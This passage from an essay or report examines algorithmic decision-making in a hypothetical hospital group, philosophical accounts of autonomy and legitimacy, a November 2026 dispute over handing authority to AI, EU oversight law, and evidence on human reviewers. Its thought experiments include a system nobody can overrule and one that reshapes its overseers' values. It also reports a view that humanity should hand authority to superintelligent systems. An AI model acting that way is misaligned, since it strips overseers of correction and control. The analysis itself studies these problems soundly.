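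The MIT research team's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough when risks come from competition, the replacement of human labour or market concentration. It also mentions competition policy and labour protections. Even if its model had better guardrails, the hospital group could still end up with only one possible supplier and nobody who can plan beds by hand.

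## Whether autonomy is lost when the decisions are better

Suppose the hospital group's system never made a mistake. Patients would wait less, no ward would run short of nurses, and nobody would need to worry about missed errors. If people still lost something, it would be something other than good results. Philosophers usually try to explain such a loss in terms of autonomy or freedom, but they disagree about what these require.

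### Accounts of autonomy and freedom

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will, as summarised in lecture notes from Pomona College, is about how a person's desires relate to each other. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be her will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug because he craves it but wishes that the craving did not move him, so he acts against his own will. A willing addict is delighted with his craving. He would take the drug even if he were not, so his will is not free, but Frankfurt holds that he still takes it "freely and of his own free will".

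One manager might sign the bed list unread because she is tired, while wishing she were someone who checked it. Another might be glad to leave the system alone because he has concluded that it plans better than he does. On Frankfurt's account, only the second manager acts on a desire he endorses.

Gerald Dworkin also asks whether people endorse their desires, but he adds that manipulation or deception must not have produced the endorsement. *Disputing Autonomy* classes Frankfurt's approach as structural and Dworkin's as procedural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites Dworkin for the view that freedom concerns particular acts, while autonomy concerns the person as a whole. A smoker who cannot quit may still be autonomous overall, and so may a manager who defers to software about beds.

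Joseph Raz set three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence (Davradou and Wood, 2000, *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*). His best-known example is a man who has fallen into a pit. The man's mind is sound and nobody is interfering with him, but he has only trivial choices, so he cannot lead his life on his own terms.

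Philip Pettit's account is about freedom from other people's power. Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, declines to use this ideal. He thinks that eliminating the possibility of interference is impossible and undesirable, and that the ideal merges concerns he prefers to treat separately: the risk of wrongful interference, equality between people, and a community's ability to shape its own institutions.

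### Three versions of the hospital system

The hospital group's system could take three forms. The removable system always recommends the best plan by the board's standards, and the board can drop it at a month's notice. The permanent system recommends equally good plans, but nobody in the group can remove or overrule it. The formative system can also be removed, but years of reading its summaries have changed what the managers care about. They now put cost first, as its plans do, and no longer want to remove it.

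| Account | Removable system | Permanent system | Formative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: endorsed desires | Managers who endorse relying on it act freely | Managers who endorse relying on it act freely | They act freely, since they endorse what they now want |
| Dworkin: endorsement with an acceptable history | Autonomous, if they came to endorse it without manipulation | Autonomous, on the same condition | Not autonomous, if the change bypassed their judgement |
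| Raz: options and independence | Autonomous, if the alternatives are real | Less autonomous, at least at work | Less autonomous, if the system manipulated them |
| Pettit: non-domination | Free, if they have a say in removing it | Unfree, if somebody controls the system | Unfree, if somebody could steer the changes at will |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the removable system, but much depends on whether the group could actually remove it. In the earlier example of growing dependence, leaving the vendor after five years cost £2.5 million. A one-month exit clause would not make that system removable in practice.

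Having more options does not always make people more autonomous. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that some options entice people away from their own plans. A manager who has decided to check every list may be less autonomous once the software offers an "approve all" button on a busy morning.

The accounts disagree about the permanent system. If a manager wholeheartedly wants to follow it, Frankfurt's account implies that she acts freely even though she has no alternative. Wall argues that a life still lacks something if the person living it has no control over it, even if it happens to fit everything they value. He also imagines a person who deliberates carefully among several options, picks one, and then learns that it was the only one available. A manager might feel the same if she discovered that the override button she had never needed was not connected to anything.

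The reason nobody can remove the system also matters. If the vendor refuses to release the group from its contract, the vendor has power over the managers, and Pettit's account explains what is wrong. If nobody remembers how to plan beds by hand, the managers are more like the man in the pit, since they lack options even if nobody dominates them. Wall thinks philosophers usually overstate how much interference by other people matters, compared with natural obstacles, to the value of a person's options.

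Even if the board chose the permanent system freely, the organisation could still lose autonomy. Wall distinguishes a life that someone autonomously chose once from one in which they keep making their own decisions. He adopts the second as his idea of an autonomous life, because a free choice can take away much of a person's later autonomy. The distinction matters even more for an organisation, since a manager who joins five years later never made the original choice.

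A defender of the permanent system could also appeal to Raz's claim that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. On this view, the managers lose nothing worth having if the system blocks only inferior plans. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's claim is too strong, and Wall thinks that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range of choice.

Wall assumes, following Robert Nozick, that valuable things often have no single correct ranking. A plan that keeps elderly patients near their families and a plan that shortens waits may both be good, without either being better. Even a system that is always right could rule out the bad plans but could not find the right choice between these two, because there isn't one. If it shows managers only one of them, it has made a choice that they could have made without making the decision any worse.

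The formative system, which changes what managers value, is the hardest case. Its plans are excellent by the managers' present values, but many might be poor by the values they held when they bought it. This is hard to object to on Frankfurt's account, because the managers endorse what they want. Dworkin's account allows an objection to how they came to want it. But everyone's values come from somewhere, and the Pomona College notes raise the question of whether it matters if a person's desires agree only because of her upbringing. A hospital's own training courses are also meant to change what managers care about.

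One possible test is to show the managers how their priorities changed and ask whether they would have resisted had they noticed at the time. This would detect a system that changed their priorities by hiding how cheap plans harmed people. It would fail if the system had also changed the standards by which the managers judge such harm. Measures of situational disempowerment, which compare a person's judgements with her own values, have the same weakness. The group would do better to record what its managers care about before it installs the system, and to ask people who have never used the system to review the changes.

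### Patients and staff who never chose the system

A bed manager's decisions mostly affect other people's lives. She has authority over beds for the patients' sake, so her own autonomy is a weak reason to let her keep making worse decisions. A nurse has a stronger claim to some control over her rota, because it determines when she sees her children. If she used to arrange swaps by talking to her manager, and the manager can no longer agree to them, she has lost some control over her own life even if the new rota is fairer overall.

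Patients have the strongest claim to make decisions about their own bodies. Wall notes the widespread view that a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining treatment, even when treatment would be in her best interests. A perfect diagnostic system would not weaken her right to refuse, because the decision is hers whether or not she is the better judge of medicine. Better decisions can therefore justify taking a choice away from a manager without justifying taking one away from a patient.

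In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that debates about human oversight usually centre on the professional who uses the system and neglect the person subject to the decision. Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between opting, in which a person confronts a life-changing choice and makes it her own, and drifting, in which she enters a new life through inertia or procedure. Suppose the hospital's system classes an elderly man as unlikely to manage at home, and staff give his family a list of three care homes. The family has options, but nobody has asked whether he would accept the risk of a fall to live in his own house. He may drift into a care home while everybody believes he and his family chose it.

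Removing the system would not automatically give patients more power. They could not dismiss the bed manager before, and she may have been careless or biased. But a patient could plead with her, and a bad manager affected only one hospital. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company that makes it could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another. No individual previously had that power outside the proper legislative and judicial processes.

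### The threat of algocracy

When a public body makes the decisions, people who never chose the system may have to obey the results. Danaher asks whether such decisions can be legitimate, meaning that the procedure behind them has the moral standing to bind people. He models his argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Danaher restates Estlund's argument as follows.

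1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, against which people ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of these outcomes than others.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate if authority is concentrated in a knowledgeable elite.

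Estlund presents this as a threat, and he rejects rule by such an elite. He thinks that a legitimate procedure must be justifiable to people by reasons they can understand. Danaher points out that people might favour algorithms for the same reason that they might favour an elite, namely superior knowledge. He then argues:

5. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
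6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
7. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Premise 5 depends on what makes a procedure legitimate. Someone who cared only about results would reject it, but might then have to accept cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. Caring only about procedure is also a problem, because it might mean accepting a respectful process that reliably led to disaster. Danaher thinks results and procedure both matter, so a large enough gain in results could outweigh some loss of participation. His premise therefore identifies a drawback of algorithmic government, but does not show that the drawback is always too great.

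Danaher thinks taxpayers need to understand an algorithm that selects them for an audit well enough to scrutinise the factors it uses. He does not think they need to know every detail, but he considers it insufficient to tell them only that the algorithm finds likely tax evaders.

Danaher illustrates premise 6 with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm stores goods wherever there is space. Workers understand the purpose, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. He gives three reasons why designers might not make public systems easier to understand. Trade secrets and the fear that people will game the systems keep them hidden, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each algorithm interacts with many others. The premise is weaker for simple systems. The hospital group's scoring formula has two terms and a weight, so the board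 could easily explain it, although the forecasts that feed into it would be harder to explain.

Danaher rejects resistance, which means blocking or dismantling these systems, because they are already widespread and often hard to notice. More importantly, people would lose real benefits. For example, understaffed tax agencies can use algorithms to find evasion that would otherwise deprive public services of money. Danaher also discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. He does not fully accept it, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful design might make some procedures fairer.

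He then considers four ways to accommodate the systems while keeping people involved, and finds problems with each:

- **Human review.** Reviewers may be unable to understand the system. If only experts can, citizens have to trust the experts, and rule by algorithm gives way to rule by the knowledgeable.
- **Enhancing people's minds.** Drugs or implants might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but modest improvements would not let anyone follow a system that analyses billions of data points.
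- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens could record officials as officials record them, but recordings do not explain an algorithm's reasoning.
- **Partnership with personal algorithms.** Citizens could use their own AI to interpret the government's. They would depend on whoever designed it, and might simply defer to it. Merging human minds with machines remains speculative.

Chatbots have since made the last idea much more practical. A citizen can now ask one to explain a tax decision in plain language, but a company still trains the chatbot, and she may have no way to check whether its explanation matches what the tax agency's software did. Danaher supported his worry about deference with the example of chess, where the people who worked best with computers were those who did not second-guess them too much. The example is stronger now because chess programs are so good that a human partner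 adds little.

Danaher concludes that a combination of review and enhancement may be the most viable answer, but he is pessimistic about achieving it in time. His standard may be too demanding. Citizens already rely on experts to explain monetary policy and drug safety, and most people do not regard every such decision as illegitimate. Danaher replies that this dependence is a compromise to overcome if possible, and that AI may make it worse. That is a reason to limit dependence on experts, but it does not show that review by experts is worthless.

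### Opacity, rights and the authority to govern

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. For example, if a ministry cannot say why it stopped someone's benefits, that person cannot defend themselves. It is much less clear that anyone has grounds for complaint if nobody can follow the calculations that time a city's traffic lights.

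Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. The usual standards of legitimacy would then apply to them with less force, and critics would need new arguments against rule by algorithm. This point has limited relevance to advisory systems, because the person or organisation they advise still has obligations. For example, a ministry that acts on software's recommendation about a benefit claim owes the claimant a reason, even if the software owes her nothing.

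In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar asks three questions that apply to any power, including that principal's: what its holders use it for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to hold it. Good results are relevant only to the first question. His example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar denies that it has the authority to govern, because the company created it unilaterally. In his view, authority must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

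Lazar writes mainly about software that connects people, such as social media and search engines, and he explicitly excludes tools that only inform a judge's or an official's decision. But he holds that all power relations face the same three questions, so they apply to a public hospital too. Suppose the hospital's plans are excellent, it publishes its scoring formula, and patients can challenge the results. If a vendor's engineer chose how much waiting time is worth a pound, the arrangement would still fail on the question of who holds the power. It would do better if a board accountable to the public made that choice.

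Lazar also explains why a system that nobody can disobey is troubling even if its rules are good. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online society whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. It needs no police because nobody can break the rules. Law has what he calls accidental virtues. A government usually has to publish a law for people to follow it, and people can break it openly to show that it is wrong. In a hospital emergency, a nurse can ignore a bad written rule and defend herself afterwards, but she has no such choice with software that prevents her from opening the spare ward.

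In his other paper, he argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the people a decision affects. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether officials are using their power properly. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent thousands of people notices of supposed welfare debts, and an explanation of how it worked revealed that it averaged their incomes in a way the law did not allow.

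Lazar compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who bases every decision on horoscopes and, by luck, prospers. He thinks she is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison seems unfair when the system is well tested, because the horoscope reader has no good reason to trust her astrologer, whereas a manager who has seen a careful trial of the system has good reason to trust it. But the manager still doesn't know the particular reasons for tonight's plan, which she will need if a patient's family asks why their father has to move.

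### Handing over decisions or keeping them

The usual example in favour of handing over decisions is the self-driving car. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports proponents' argument that once statistics show autonomous cars to be safer, people should logically drive far less, if at all. The argument is strongest when it considers the other people affected by a decision. Pedestrians have not agreed to bear extra risk so that a driver can enjoy being in charge, nor have patients agreed to wait longer so that a manager can exercise her judgement.

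But driving is an unusually good case for automation. People broadly agree that crashes are bad, and cars make so many similar journeys that researchers can measure whether automation reduces crashes. Hospital budgets are harder to judge because they involve deciding how much one group of patients' pain counts against another's, and a hospital adopts only a few budgets in a decade.

Keeping the right to override also limits the harm when the system fails. Suppose that in an ordinary year the hospital group would have 100 serious errors if the system decided alone, and 110 if managers could overrule it, because they sometimes overrule good plans. In a year when the system fails badly, there would be 600 errors without overrides and 300 with them. Allowing overrides adds 10 errors in an ordinary year and prevents 300 in a bad one, so it reduces errors on average if the chance of a bad year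 is above 10/310, or about 3.2%.

A good record would take many years to settle the question. If the chance of a bad year were exactly 3.2%, the group would still have about a 72% chance of ten good years in a row. And if managers can no longer recognise a failure, patients suffer the ten extra errors and the insurance gives them no protection.

Even if the override caused more errors than it prevented, there could be a case for leaving some decisions to people. People who decide their hospital's priorities together treat one another as equals, and they can change their minds as their values develop. This argument is much stronger for control of the priorities than for control of tonight's bed list. Its defenders should acknowledge that patients may die because a community chose to decide for itself. Most people already accept a similar trade-off in politics, where few would give up elections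 even if an expert council governed slightly better.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about this question in November 2026. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency and control over the future, that would be "a terrible sales pitch".

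On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that such remarks were part of a growing reaction against a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with discussions there described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Critics had not publicly named the company. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one from February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. She noted that Amodei had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

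Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI, and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

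The report and the denial are partly compatible, because some employees can hold a view their chief executive rejects. Amodei's February remark also fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. The evidence about employees comes from anonymous sources and does not show how many hold the view. All these companies sell products that automate more and more work, so their leaders' statements about human control are weak evidence of how those products will affect it.

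Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to draw inside an organisation. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and, where necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community. By that definition, a self-driving car performs a task when it takes a passenger to the station, but whoever decides how much risk it may impose on cyclists to save her a minute is governing. In a hospital group, forecasting admissions is a task, while deciding how to weigh waiting times against money is governing on a small scale. A system that draws up the group's whole budget does both, and a board that believes it has delegated only a task may never discuss that trade-off.

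## Whether human oversight works as a safeguard

Lawmakers have mostly responded to automated decisions by requiring that a person be able to review them. Under these rules, software may draw up a hospital group's budget as long as somebody competent can examine the result and refuse it. This protects patients and staff only if reviewers examine results properly and refuse bad ones, and much of the evidence suggests that they often don't.

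### What European law requires of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that organisations use in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

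Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. This duty is modest, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. A provider might also argue that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

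According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system listed in the Act's Annex III helps to make decisions about people, the organisation must also tell those people that it is using the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Even then, an EU hospital's bed-planning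 software might not count as high-risk, although software that ranks emergency patients by urgency would.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to demand human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

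The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole, because a company could pay somebody to click "approve" and then say that a person made the decision.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

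SCHUFA's argument rests on the lender's formal authority to refuse the loan. The CJEU looked at how lenders used the scores. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22, which prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies.

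The court also wanted to make sure the applicant could get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she could not demand one from the agency, because the agency would have decided nothing. The bank could not give her one either, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

This comes close to a legal test of real authority, based on what usually happens after the software produces its result, regardless of who signs the letter. By the same reasoning, if a hospital's software classed an elderly man as unable to manage at home, and staff almost always sent patients with that classification to a care home, the classification might count as the decision.

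But the test has limits. The finding about banks concerned low scores, and a good score might not guarantee a loan. SCHUFA may therefore have had something like a veto over lending without controlling who got a loan. The test also requires proof of how other people use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this case.

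The judgment also does not specify how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer who studied every file and agreed with 98% of low scores would have the same agreement rate as one who accepted 98% of them without opening a file. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so it would not cover software that divides a budget between wards, however closely the board followed it.

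### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU decided what people can learn about automated decisions that affect them. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. The agency that made the assessment told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

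The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might explain that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

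An agency can no longer use trade secrets to justify a blanket refusal to explain. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The ruling gives a role to the person affected by the decision, whom most oversight rules leave out. Ji complains that research on human control of AI centres on the professional who uses the system. The person affected often knows more about her own case than the professional does and has a stronger reason to look for mistakes. But an explanation of what would have changed the result assumes that the system is measuring the right thing. The elderly man might learn that he would have passed with a stair lift, when he disputes how much risk of a fall justifies moving him out of his house.

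The right also helps only people who use it, after the decision has already affected them.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for some form of human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, and some relied on officials' discretion. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of the seven defined the word precisely.

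He first objects that people cannot do what these policies assume. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often override software that assesses defendants before trial, frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. They have also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. A right to override therefore allows officials to reject good advice, and it does not stop them from accepting bad advice.

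Green's second objection is that the rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the risk software described earlier, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, yet if the score is meant to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness then apply in full.

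He also cites Austria's employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

The argument about legitimacy depends only partly on reviewers' ability. Green argues that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system that should not exist, such as one that accurately carries out unjust surveillance, and that their competence would make the system harder to oppose. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm and test any proposed oversight before they adopt it, and to submit both to public approval.

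Human overseers do sometimes catch mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score calls reporting possible child neglect or abuse, and a technical fault made it display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions in the same county. They found that if staff had simply followed the software, the rates at which they investigated Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points, but the staff's own decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

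Green acknowledges the first of these studies but thinks most of the evidence points the other way. One county's call screeners are probably not the only officials who could do this, but they could get information that many reviewers lack by listening to the caller and looking up family records.

Another reply is that whether an override is harmful sometimes depends on a value judgement. A judge who detains more people than the software recommends may be giving more weight to possible victims than its designers did. Critics can still object to that weighting, which also doesn't explain why defendants with the same score fare differently by race.

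The AI Act also relies less on human oversight than Green's criticism might suggest. It treats oversight as a protection against risks that remain after providers have met its other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. Green does not show that governments would have adopted fewer bad systems without oversight rules. *Loomis* is his best evidence, because the court's permission depended on the judge's discretion. The Austrian case shows only that an agency found oversight useful as a defence.

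### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent a failure may still be useful to the organisation as someone to hold responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut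 down the reactor.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also said in its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

Police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation and insisted that the technology had not failed. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

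Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident. The model by Holstein and colleagues also gives a reason to keep some responsibility with reviewers, since it implies that a manager with nothing at stake would have little reason to check a plan. But the threat of blame can only encourage her to check if she has the means to do so. If she has four minutes and one screen, it makes her job worse without making the patients safer.

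### What override rates can show

One way to find out whether officials are using their judgement is to count how often they depart from the software's recommendations. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger that victims of domestic violence face. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases.

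These figures are hard to compare. The EDPS does not state the period or the number of assessments behind the VioGén figure. 95% of a few hundred difficult cases would mean something different from 95% of all cases, most of which might be easy.

Even if the total number of assessments were known, a low override rate would not show whether officials were right to agree with the system. Suppose a system makes 1,000 assessments, each with two possible answers, and gets 50 wrong. Four reviewers each check all 1,000.

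| Reviewer | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Mistakes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides every wrong answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 95 |
| Overrides only right answers | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first three reviewers all agree with the system 95% of the time, but one removes every mistake and another doubles the number of mistakes. The reviewer who never overrides the system does better than two of those three.

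European and British data protection bodies have nevertheless advised that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, according to Green. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to investigate, but setting a target for disagreement could do harm. If the reviewers in the example had to override 10% of assessments, even a reviewer who identified every error would have to override 50 correct assessments to reach the quota.

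Some mistakes may also do more harm than others. If failing to protect a woman in danger is 20 times as bad as protecting one who is safe, an officer should raise the risk level whenever there is more than a 1 in 21 chance that she is in danger. The officer would be right to make these overrides even though most of them would turn out to be unnecessary.

To judge human reviewers, an organisation needs to know which of their overrides were correct and which errors they missed. This can be difficult to establish. If police protect a woman and no violence follows, nobody can tell whether the protection worked or she had been safe all along.

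*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm in American bail decisions. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness, a difference that an average override rate would not show. These better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to recent dramatic events.

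Another option is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could occasionally show its managers a bad plan, provided that something stopped the plan from taking effect if they approved it.

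### Whether people and AI do better together

Field studies are scarce, but there are many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, humans and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while results were significantly better in content-creation tasks.

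The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but where the AI was better, adding people made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations usually adopt a system because it outperforms their staff. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and the EDPS quotes her conclusion that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

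However, the same analysis found that people with AI did considerably better than people without it. A hospital that gives its planners a good system should therefore expect better plans, though perhaps not as good as if it let the system decide alone. Averages across ordinary cases are also weak evidence about rare disasters, which are one of the main reasons for keeping a reviewer. And a person who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its results. If a bed-planning system is right 95% of the time, and a manager corrects it only in the 2% of cases where she knows of a problem, such as a broken lift, that makes its plan unworkable, together they are right 97% of the time.

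The experiments also predate today's models. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it now probably outperforms people in more of the tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues covered. If reviewers still tend to lower accuracy where AI outperforms people, they will now do so more often. The trial described earlier, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, fits this pattern.

The EDPS reports on a later study by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people would correct a system's unfairness. In the experiments, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they put their company's interests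 ahead of fairness. The difficulty was the reviewers' priorities rather than accuracy, and better explanations of the software would probably not have changed those priorities.

### Conditions for meaningful oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS's examples of failed oversight suggest that, in more practical terms, the reviewer needs time, competence, independent information, the power to refuse, and freedom from punishment for refusing.

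Time is the easiest condition of effective oversight to check. A manager who signs forty decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift has about 11 minutes for each, if she does nothing else. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 22 of them at most. Her organisation could assign colleagues to share the work, or let her concentrate on the decisions that matter most, but it could not truthfully claim that she had properly checked all forty.

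A competent reviewer knows how the system fails. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly had too little training to interpret the scores of a tool that predicts severe violence between partners. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's mistakes, because research has found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. Green cites research showing that training cannot eliminate this bias, so the organisation would still have to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

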